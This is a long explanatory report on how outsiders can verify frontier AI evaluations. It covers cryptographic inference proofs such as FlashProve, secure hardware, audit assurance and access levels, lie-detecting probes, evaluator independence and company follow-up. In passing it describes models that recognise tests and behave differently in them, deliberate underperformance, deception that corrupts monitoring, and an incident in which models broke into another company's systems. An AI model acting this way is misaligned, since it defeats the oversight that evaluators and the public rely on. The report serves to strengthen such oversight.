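The checker picks two random numbers, such as *r* = (2, 3), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. *Br* is (28, 38), so *A*(*Br*) is (104, 236), which matches *Cr*. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, *Cr* would be (104, 239) and the checker would notice. The checker would miss this change only if the second random number were 0. If the checker does the arithmetic modulo a prime *p* and draws each number from the *p* possible values, a false *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying them the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million.

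The provider must not know the random numbers in advance, or it could choose errors that the check would miss. Systems like FlashProve therefore calculate them by applying a hash function, which turns any file into an unpredictable string of digits, to the provider's earlier claims. If the provider alters a claim, the random numbers change. FlashProve aims for 128-bit security, meaning that a forger would need around 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) steps.

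In the toy example, the checker sees *A* and *B*. A zero-knowledge proof hides such values, and FlashProve's proofs do not reveal the weights or the intermediate results. The user learns only that the committed weights, run according to the stated rules, give this output for this input. If the provider secretly added instructions to the tester's question, it normally could not prove that the model gives that answer to the question alone.

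According to 孙, FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, or overall design. Meta loses nothing by this because Maverick's design is public. Developers of closed models may be reluctant to reveal theirs, which could include the parameter counts that outsiders now have to guess when estimating training compute.

### FlashProve's speed

Anthropic tested FlashProve on the public Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, takes about 39 minutes, and that one H100 chip then produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second. It also reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

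Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that the only earlier proof for this model, by a system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so its time is not directly comparable with FlashProve's. But its proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check.

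The figure of 110 tokens a second is easy to misread. Anthropic's researchers proved 24 requests together in about 223 seconds. Each request had a window of 1,024 tokens, which included the prompt, so the speed is

$$\frac{24\times1{,}024}{223}\approx110\text{ tokens a second}$$

In this main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, so the system verified 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. The researchers also checked every token of the replies and found no measurable increase in the time. The system then verified 39.1 reply tokens a second, which implies that the replies averaged about 363 tokens.

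Generating the proofs took 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same requests, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The comparison was with prefill, in which a model processes a whole text at once. Models normally generate replies one token at a time, which takes more computing per token, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that spends most of its time generating text.

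### The cost of proving a benchmark run

If each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions fits into one window with its answer, the provider needs nine batches of up to 24 requests, which take about 33 minutes on one H100. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, this costs just over a dollar. The proofs would fill 3.7 GB, and checking them one after another would take just under an hour.

Models that reason at length need far more tokens. The table assumes 32,000 tokens per question, the allowance in the earlier Claude Sonnet example, and then a model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for Claude Opus 4.

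| Run of GPQA Diamond | Tokens | Time on one H100 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maverick, short answers | 0.2 million | 33 minutes | $1 |
| Maverick, long reasoning | 6.3 million | 16 hours | $32 |
| Model with 450 billion active parameters, long reasoning | 6.3 million | 18 days | $850 |

FlashProve cannot yet prove the last two runs, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. A provider cannot avoid this limit by splitting a long answer into pieces, since each token depends on everything before it. The estimates are also too low, because the work per token grows with the length of the text. Even so, a developer that spends millions on training could easily afford several times $850 to prove an important result.

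Proving every reply to every customer would take much more computation, but random checks could catch most large-scale cheating. If a provider swaps models in 10% of its replies and a checker demands proofs for 30 replies chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one swap is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The provider must send the replies before it learns which ones the checker will choose. Random checks are much less useful if the provider swaps only a handful of replies, so an evaluator testing for a dangerous ability might want a proof for every reply.

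The idea of such challenges predates FlashProve. Under a 2024 proposal for verifiable evaluations, developers would run a model on a public dataset and publish a zkSNARK proving its score. Readers could confirm the score without seeing the weights, and a customer could later challenge the provider to prove that an answer came from the same model. The researchers demonstrated the method on models much smaller than Maverick.

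### What the prototype cannot yet prove

The short window rules out most of the tests in earlier sections. AISI's token limit for hacking tasks, for example, is more than 2,000 times FlashProve's. Randomness in a model's output is another difficulty. In the main test, FlashProve proved that the output token was the one the model scored highest, but many services choose at random among the likely tokens so that answers vary. A provider that controlled the random numbers could draw repeatedly until the model gave a convenient answer, then produce a valid proof of that answer. To prevent this, the tester would have to supply the random numbers or be able to check where they came from.

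The researchers also proved a simplified model, a public version of Maverick that stores each weight in four bits and that they converted to use whole numbers. Ordinary chips round as they calculate, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which token scores highest. If an honest provider serves one version and proves another, some genuine answers may therefore fail the check. A score from the full-precision model is also weak evidence of how a coarser version would perform, unless someone tests both.

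Errors in FlashProve itself could matter too. Claude helped build it, and because some of Claude's choices are hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match, so someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

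Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) present a system in *DeepProve* that proves all the tokens a model generates for a prompt. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that methods designed to protect privacy can verify a model's inference with less computation than zero-knowledge proofs.

FlashProve makes the proof after the reply, so a customer may act on a tampered answer before the check fails. This delay is less of a problem for evaluators, who can usually wait for the proofs before publishing.

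### Tests inside secure hardware

An alternative to proving the calculation is for the developer to run the test on a processor that provides evidence of what it is running. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. When a program starts, the hardware computes cryptographic fingerprints of the code and the model and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the expected ones.

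Such an arrangement, sometimes called an attestable audit, could protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. They first agree on a test program that both can read. The developer then supplies encrypted weights, and the evaluator supplies encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key only after the hardware has shown that it is running the agreed program. The program runs the test, publishes the score with a signed statement of which code and model produced it, and deletes everything else. A closed model could then answer FrontierMath's private problems without its developer seeing them.

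This approach can be much faster than FlashProve because the chip runs the model almost normally. It could also handle long answers and randomly chosen words if the sealed area had enough memory and the program controlled the random numbers. Companies already use the technique to protect privacy. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a machine its credentials only after checking the fingerprints of what it runs. Anthropic has designed a similar system to protect users' data and its own weights. It suggested that such a system might one day run a model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. A regulator could conceivably set a similar rule, under which a server would run only weights that an approved evaluator had tested.

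However, the checker has to trust the chip. A signature shows that something with the manufacturer's key signed the statement, so a stolen key or a design flaw could make a false statement look genuine. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways into these sealed areas, especially when they could physically handle the machine. That is a serious weakness if the developer hosts the test on its own premises. Using a neutral data centre would reduce the risk, but the developer would have to send its weights there.

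A zero-knowledge proof requires trust in mathematics and in the checking program, which anyone can inspect. Such a proof would be valuable between parties that don't trust the same hardware supplier, such as an American inspector and a Chinese developer. Secure hardware seems more practical for now when a company and an evaluator already cooperate, because it can handle the long tests that matter most.

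### What a proved score leaves open

If Model Q's developer had attached a valid proof to each of the model's 50 failed attempts, everyone could be confident that Model Q's weights had produced the failing answers. But the proofs would not reveal the nine passes with a search tool, which would still be in the company's files, and the rule-out would still probably be wrong.

Anthropic suggests using proofs to document a model's failures. In an example 孙 describes, a provider proves that a model used at least a million tokens examining a piece of code without finding a security flaw. The proof would stop the provider from inventing the search. But the provider could still give the model a poor prompt and prove a million tokens of useless work, or make 100 attempts and supply proofs only for the failures.

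An evaluator can prevent some of this by fixing the questions, prompts and number of attempts in advance and demanding a proof for each attempt, so that a missing proof would be obvious. The evaluator still could not tell whether the company had privately run a different test with a worse result.

Regulators would face a similar problem if they used proofs to limit AI development. Some proposals would require companies to use their chips to run existing models instead of training stronger ones. A company could prove that it had done the required work, but Sun notes that it could still have trained other models. To rule that out, inspectors would also need to account for all its chips.

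A cryptographic proof can't fix a bad test, such as one with mistakes in its answer key. The proof would still be valid if the model had memorised the questions or been trained to fail deliberately. When the model uses tools during a test, the proof covers what it wrote after seeing a search result, but does not establish that the search engine returned that result.

If a developer changes a single weight, the model's fingerprint changes completely, although the model may behave exactly as before. A regulator comparing fingerprints can therefore see that the tested and deployed models differ, but not whether the difference matters. Developers that update their models often would need either repeated tests or a rule about which changes are harmless, and somebody would have to check the changes against that rule.

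Cryptographic proof would address model substitution, which arguably has not been the main problem so far. In the disputes over o3 and GPT-6 Astra, the model version was only part of the explanation, and outsiders would have learned at least as much from a complete list of settings and runs as from proof of the model's identity. Such proof matters more as tests come to have legal consequences, because a company then has more to gain from showing inspectors one model and selling another. Developers may also want the technology themselves, since it could reveal that an employee or intruder had tampered with a model in use.

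### The five checks

The claim that these weights gave this output for this input is precise, and the checking program either accepts or rejects the proof. A missing proof is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a swapped model, a rounding difference or a provider that didn't want to pay for one.

Anyone with an ordinary computer could check a proof without access to the weights. But the provider has to publish a commitment and produce the proofs, and Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. A third party could ask for proofs as a condition of its work. The European Commission may need them less because it can demand the weights, although it would still have to confirm that customers were getting the same model.

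The public can repeat FlashProve's check with either of two programs, one written for speed and the other written in Lean. With secure hardware, they can repeat the signature check but have to trust the manufacturer for the rest. Neither method helps anyone repeat the inference from a score to a capability.

These tools are best at confirming which model was tested, a weak point in almost every earlier case. They could also have let METR confirm that particular weights produced the scores in Anthropic's records. They do much less to show that a company has reported all its tests, because it can decline to provide a proof for any test it would prefer to hide.

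People who check a published proof can report what they find without permission. Because the proof does not reveal the model's weights, the developer also has less reason to demand a confidentiality agreement or redact the result. A test with secret questions would still need an agreement about what the evaluator may disclose.

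## How much access a check needs

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a score, but outsiders need access inside the company to find out what a developer left out of its report. People disagree about how much access they need. Two proposals from January 2026 divide outsiders' access into levels, and a study from November measured how much extra access helped in three simulated audits.

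### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information will not be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine AI companies much as accountants audit company finances, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

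| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they can catch | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal activity; samples of logs and training data; compute records; staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
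| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; any document, decision or employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; sites, at short notice | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

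AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in accounting and is as easy to misread. An auditor might report finding "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they repeat a sample of the company's own tests. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as a government checking whether another is complying with a treaty.

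Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and want the companies with the most advanced models to aim for AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

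At every level, they want auditors to consider the whole company, because an audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. For example, auditors might find that a company's main product is well controlled but never learn that its staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors could expect to find the nine passes missing from the report on Model Q, the imaginary model that seemed unable to help with a biological weapon. They could still miss them. Suppose the developer has records of 10,000 test runs, including the 50 with the search tool. An auditor who reads 100 records chosen at random has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one of those 50, and would need to read nearly 600 for a 95% chance. Auditors could search a list of every run and the tools it used more quickly, provided the developer had not shortened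 it.

Recent outside work does not match the levels of the scale exactly, and evaluators can evidently get one kind of access without another. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was at most an AAL-1 assessment, and it lasted four days rather than the weeks expected at that level. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and had the interviews and internal records expected at AAL-2, but it could not query the unreleased models, which even an AAL-1 auditor would expect to do.

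### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The information can cover the model's training data, how the company deploys it, the company's own tests, and its safeguards.

Their taxonomy adds grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box. An evaluator with grey-box access might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or retrain the model on chosen examples through the developer's servers, without full access to the model's internal activity.

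They combine the dimensions into three access levels:

1. AL1 gives evaluators black-box access, including to versions without safety training, and minimal information. The company might only state whether its own tests produced conflicting results.
2. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, such as a detailed description of how the company ran its tests.
3. AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information, including full internal reports and transcripts.

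Charnock and colleagues offer these as three interpretations of "appropriate" access, a term Europe's Code of Practice doesn't define. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As of January, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The information available at AL1 is weak evidence that a developer has reported everything. OpenAI once assured METR that nothing in the company's own results contradicted METR's findings. Model Q's developer could give the same assurance in good faith, because its staff had dismissed the runs with the search tool as unrealistic. At AL3, an evaluator could read the transcripts and disagree with that judgment.

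Under the Code, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests, and Charnock and colleagues apply that minimum to AL1 and AL2. In practice, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and Britain's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. If they take a month, though, the version they study may differ from the one customers get, because developers keep changing a model before its release.

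Charnock and colleagues do not think one dimension can generally replace another. An evaluator might read everything about a model's training data and still miss a hidden behaviour that its internal activity would reveal. But they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short test. For example, evaluators who can see the model's probabilities need fewer samples for a precise estimate.

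### What extra access buys

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested such exchanges by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many of the model's answers the probe learned from, and how large the probe was. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

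The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect manipulation, where a developer reports the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for the first task and 1,500 for the second. The third task was to detect lies in the outputs of four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

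For the last two tasks, success is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. That chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. In the table, hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output.

| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
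| Manipulation | Score rises by about 0.19 | Helps up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer shown, then by 0.01 or less with each further one | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by 0.035 at most |

A fairness gap appears in a model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more outputs to measure it. A manipulated answer is designed to look plausible, and probes given only the answers did no better than guessing, no matter how much data they had.

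For lies, more data could partly replace access to hidden layers. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With both the larger dataset and the hidden layer, they scored 0.98. How far data could replace access varied among the four models, and for one of them, Mistral, more data could fully make up for the missing layers.

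The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means that, given a lie and an honest answer, they would rate the honest answer as more likely to be a lie about a third of the time. Extra data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor who tested such a detector only on familiar kinds of lies would greatly overestimate how well it works on others.

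Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing together, and that a company unwilling to give more of one might offer more of another. This is a sensible approach to negotiation, but the study gives little guidance on rule-outs, because none of its three tasks tested whether a model had an ability and its probes could not involve retraining the audited models. Some of its charts also show only the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the scores in the same way as picking the best of Meta's 27 private models.

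### The argument for white-box access

AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that good behaviour in a black-box test is therefore becoming weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release. The argument is mainly about deception, but it also weakens conclusions that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it.

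Apollo Research asks for access to a model's unedited written reasoning, its internal activity and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as permission to retrain the model. It also proposes that outside evaluators should get the equivalent of any access a company's own staff relied on in their tests, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

Giving outsiders parity with a company's own testers avoids having to define adequate access in advance, and the rule keeps up with new methods as companies adopt them. It would also have helped with Model Q, because the developer's staff had used a search tool, so outsiders could have asked for one too. The rule achieves much less at a company whose own tests are poor, because it entitles outsiders only to the access used in those tests.

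The experiment on lies partly supports this argument. Seeing even one hidden layer helped a great deal, but it helped much less with unfamiliar lies. White-box access would give evaluators evidence they cannot get otherwise, though nobody has shown that they can interpret it reliably.

By September, Apollo Research was asking for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's, rather than access to the model alone. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo says that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this because it offers such evaluations, but the timing of the incident supports its point.

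OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### The least access for each kind of claim

A third party can confirm some claims without an evaluator inside the company. The table lists the minimum access it would need to confirm each of four kinds of claim.

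| Claim | Least access to the model | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score on a named test | Black-box access to the version tested | The questions, marking rules, harness, settings and number of runs |
| An ability shown once | None, if outsiders can check the result itself | Prompts, unedited outputs and a record of human help, if the company says the model worked alone |
| A rule-out | A version without safeguards, and permission to retrain it | Every result the developer has on that ability; at least 20 business days |
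| A rate of progress | Black-box access to a few unreleased models, chosen by the checker | Dated scores and test conditions for all models; records of compute, staffing and AI use |

An AAL-1 audit would usually be enough for the first two claims. The Jacobian counterexample needed no audit, although determining how much Alpöge guided the model would require his records.

To test a rule-out, the checker can retrain the model through the developer's servers without holding the weights. If the model still fails, the rule-out is much stronger, though another team might succeed with a better method. The developer's unpublished results matter just as much, because they would have settled the question about Model Q without a new test.

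METR would have needed to re-run some of the unreleased models behind Anthropic's trend to confirm a rate of progress. Anthropic should not choose which ones, because it could offer only those with reliable scores. Even with complete access, METR would need an experiment to measure how much of a speed-up came from AI.

### Access is not yet evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how people can ensure that evaluators' access leads to useful results. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, for example, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. But they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

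More time inside a company does not necessarily give the public more to examine. METR spent far longer at Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer block publication of a review's findings, so the public learns only that the review took place. These clauses may encourage developers to take part. Suppose ten companies agree to reviews on these terms and three of the reviews are damning. If those three companies use the clause, the public will read only the seven reassuring reviews.

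Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, borrowed from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, and a neutral party should settle disputes about whether a reason is good. Readers could treat an unpublished review with similar suspicion, but only if they know the review took place.

### The security risks

More access also gives thieves and careless insiders more opportunities. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, list seven risks:

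- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Any of these could eventually help someone use the model as a weapon. Hurel and colleagues rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from sending queries to inspecting the computers that run the model. They developed the framework through three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, some from AI companies. Google supported the project, so readers have reason to look for bias towards restricting access, but Hurel and colleagues argue for making outside evaluation workable.

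Giving evaluators access carries risks even when it isn't white-box access. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators who see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, including its size. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could also misuse it or lose control of the account.

However, companies can limit these risks without turning evaluators away. They can keep the weights on their own servers, issue accounts that expire, record what evaluators do, and require them to read the most sensitive documents on site. Companies discussing a merger already let small, separate teams study each other's secrets. Giving evaluators only the access they need also means matching access to the claim. Checking a benchmark score doesn't require the weights, but an evaluator checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous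 capability may have good reason to retrain it.

### The developers' position

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out the leading developers' shared view. It says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but do not replace it. Outsiders can confirm the company's results, test its claims by other methods or supply missing expertise. The report also says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers should protect their training data and weights.

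Much of this is reasonable, since a company's staff know its systems better than any outsider, and few outside organisations have both the technical skill and the security to do this work. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that repeating every test would be expensive and that some tests depend on tools a company cannot safely share. It suggests checking models lightly when they are far from a dangerous threshold and testing them more thoroughly when they are near one.

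A developer that decides what information a check needs may leave out something important. Model Q's developer would probably have said that assessors needed only the published tests, because its staff saw no value in the others. A developer also cannot know in advance which document will reveal a mistake it has made. If developers share only what they consider necessary, an auditor or regulator should be able to challenge that decision. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for independent mediation would allow this.

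Developers have promised more since the Forum's report came out in August 2025, including in the White House accord, but the report's view of the assessor's role has lasted. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) still describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards.

### Who pays evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. A few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they had helped to evaluate. The rest of the funding came largely from a few recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

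Taking no money from developers doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He imagines an evaluator whose main donor has invested in the company under review, and who receives a lucrative job offer from that company during the work. He argues that the standard lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does not cover pending job offers. METR disclosed a job offer from Anthropic to a member of its team, but Bak-Coleman would prefer not to depend on evaluators disclosing such offers voluntarily.

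AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that payment must not depend on the findings. The signatories also ask companies to bring in several evaluators and let them report where they disagree.

Even under these conditions, an evaluator still needs the company to invite it back, which is the incentive Bak-Coleman finds hardest to regulate. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The pollution audits in Gujarat are good evidence for changing who pays, but that experiment also assigned auditors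 at random, which would stop a company from punishing a harsh auditor.

### Who can afford to be one

The simplest audit costs $300,000 or more, so few organisations could pay for one themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. They asked who had designed each test and who controlled the computers, models and money behind it. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence.

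Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya may still have been able to repeat the test alone. But a country that cannot run a test has to trust the countries that can, even about risks to its own citizens.

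More money for computing would help outsiders check some claims, but it would not reveal an unpublished result in a company's files. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries can do as much as extra access when checking fairness, so a well-funded outsider could check fairness without the developer's cooperation.

### What companies do with the findings

Better audits will not make models safer if companies ignore them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public signs that companies had responded to outside evaluations. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classed 179 of the findings as revealing a significant risk in an identifiable model or developer.

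They found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding that prompted it. Of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, 40 influenced government policy in some documented way, and only one led to binding action.

The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on. A developer might fix a problem quietly, or stay silent to avoid drawing attention to a weakness that criminals could still exploit. The strict definition also leaves out companies that made the right change but did not say why. Still, the result means outsiders usually can't tell whether an evaluation changed anything, so they can't tell whether a published finding still applies to the model on sale.

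Aviation and drug regulation includes formal duties to respond and follow up, and the Belfer Center authors recommend similar duties for AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one approach, in which the company would document its corrections and the verifier would test again to see whether the problem was gone and to look for new ones. The verifier would therefore need access after the first report, when the company may have less reason to welcome it back.

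### The five checks

An assurance level describes how thorough an audit was, so even an AAL-4 audit cannot make a vague claim testable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and criteria where necessary, not just accept the company's.

The public would get little direct evidence at any level. A third party could access most of what it needed for a rule-out at AAL-2 and nearly all of it at AAL-3. However, the proposals alone do not give third parties a legal right to that access. A regulator may have that right, as in Europe, but lack the staff to use it.

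Auditors at AAL-2 can repeat a sample of the company's tests and question the reasoning behind its conclusions. At AAL-4, several separate teams would do this, which would reveal where experts disagree. Readers of a public summary could not repeat the tests or the judgments.

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors check that the audited model is the one in use. They can look for missing results by sampling the company's records, but they could not be confident of finding a large secret training run until AAL-3, where they could account for nearly all of the company's computing.

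Under most of these proposals, the company and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted copy. An evaluator with a right to publish can at least say what the public version leaves out, but one that has signed an exit clause may be able to say only that it took part in the evaluation.
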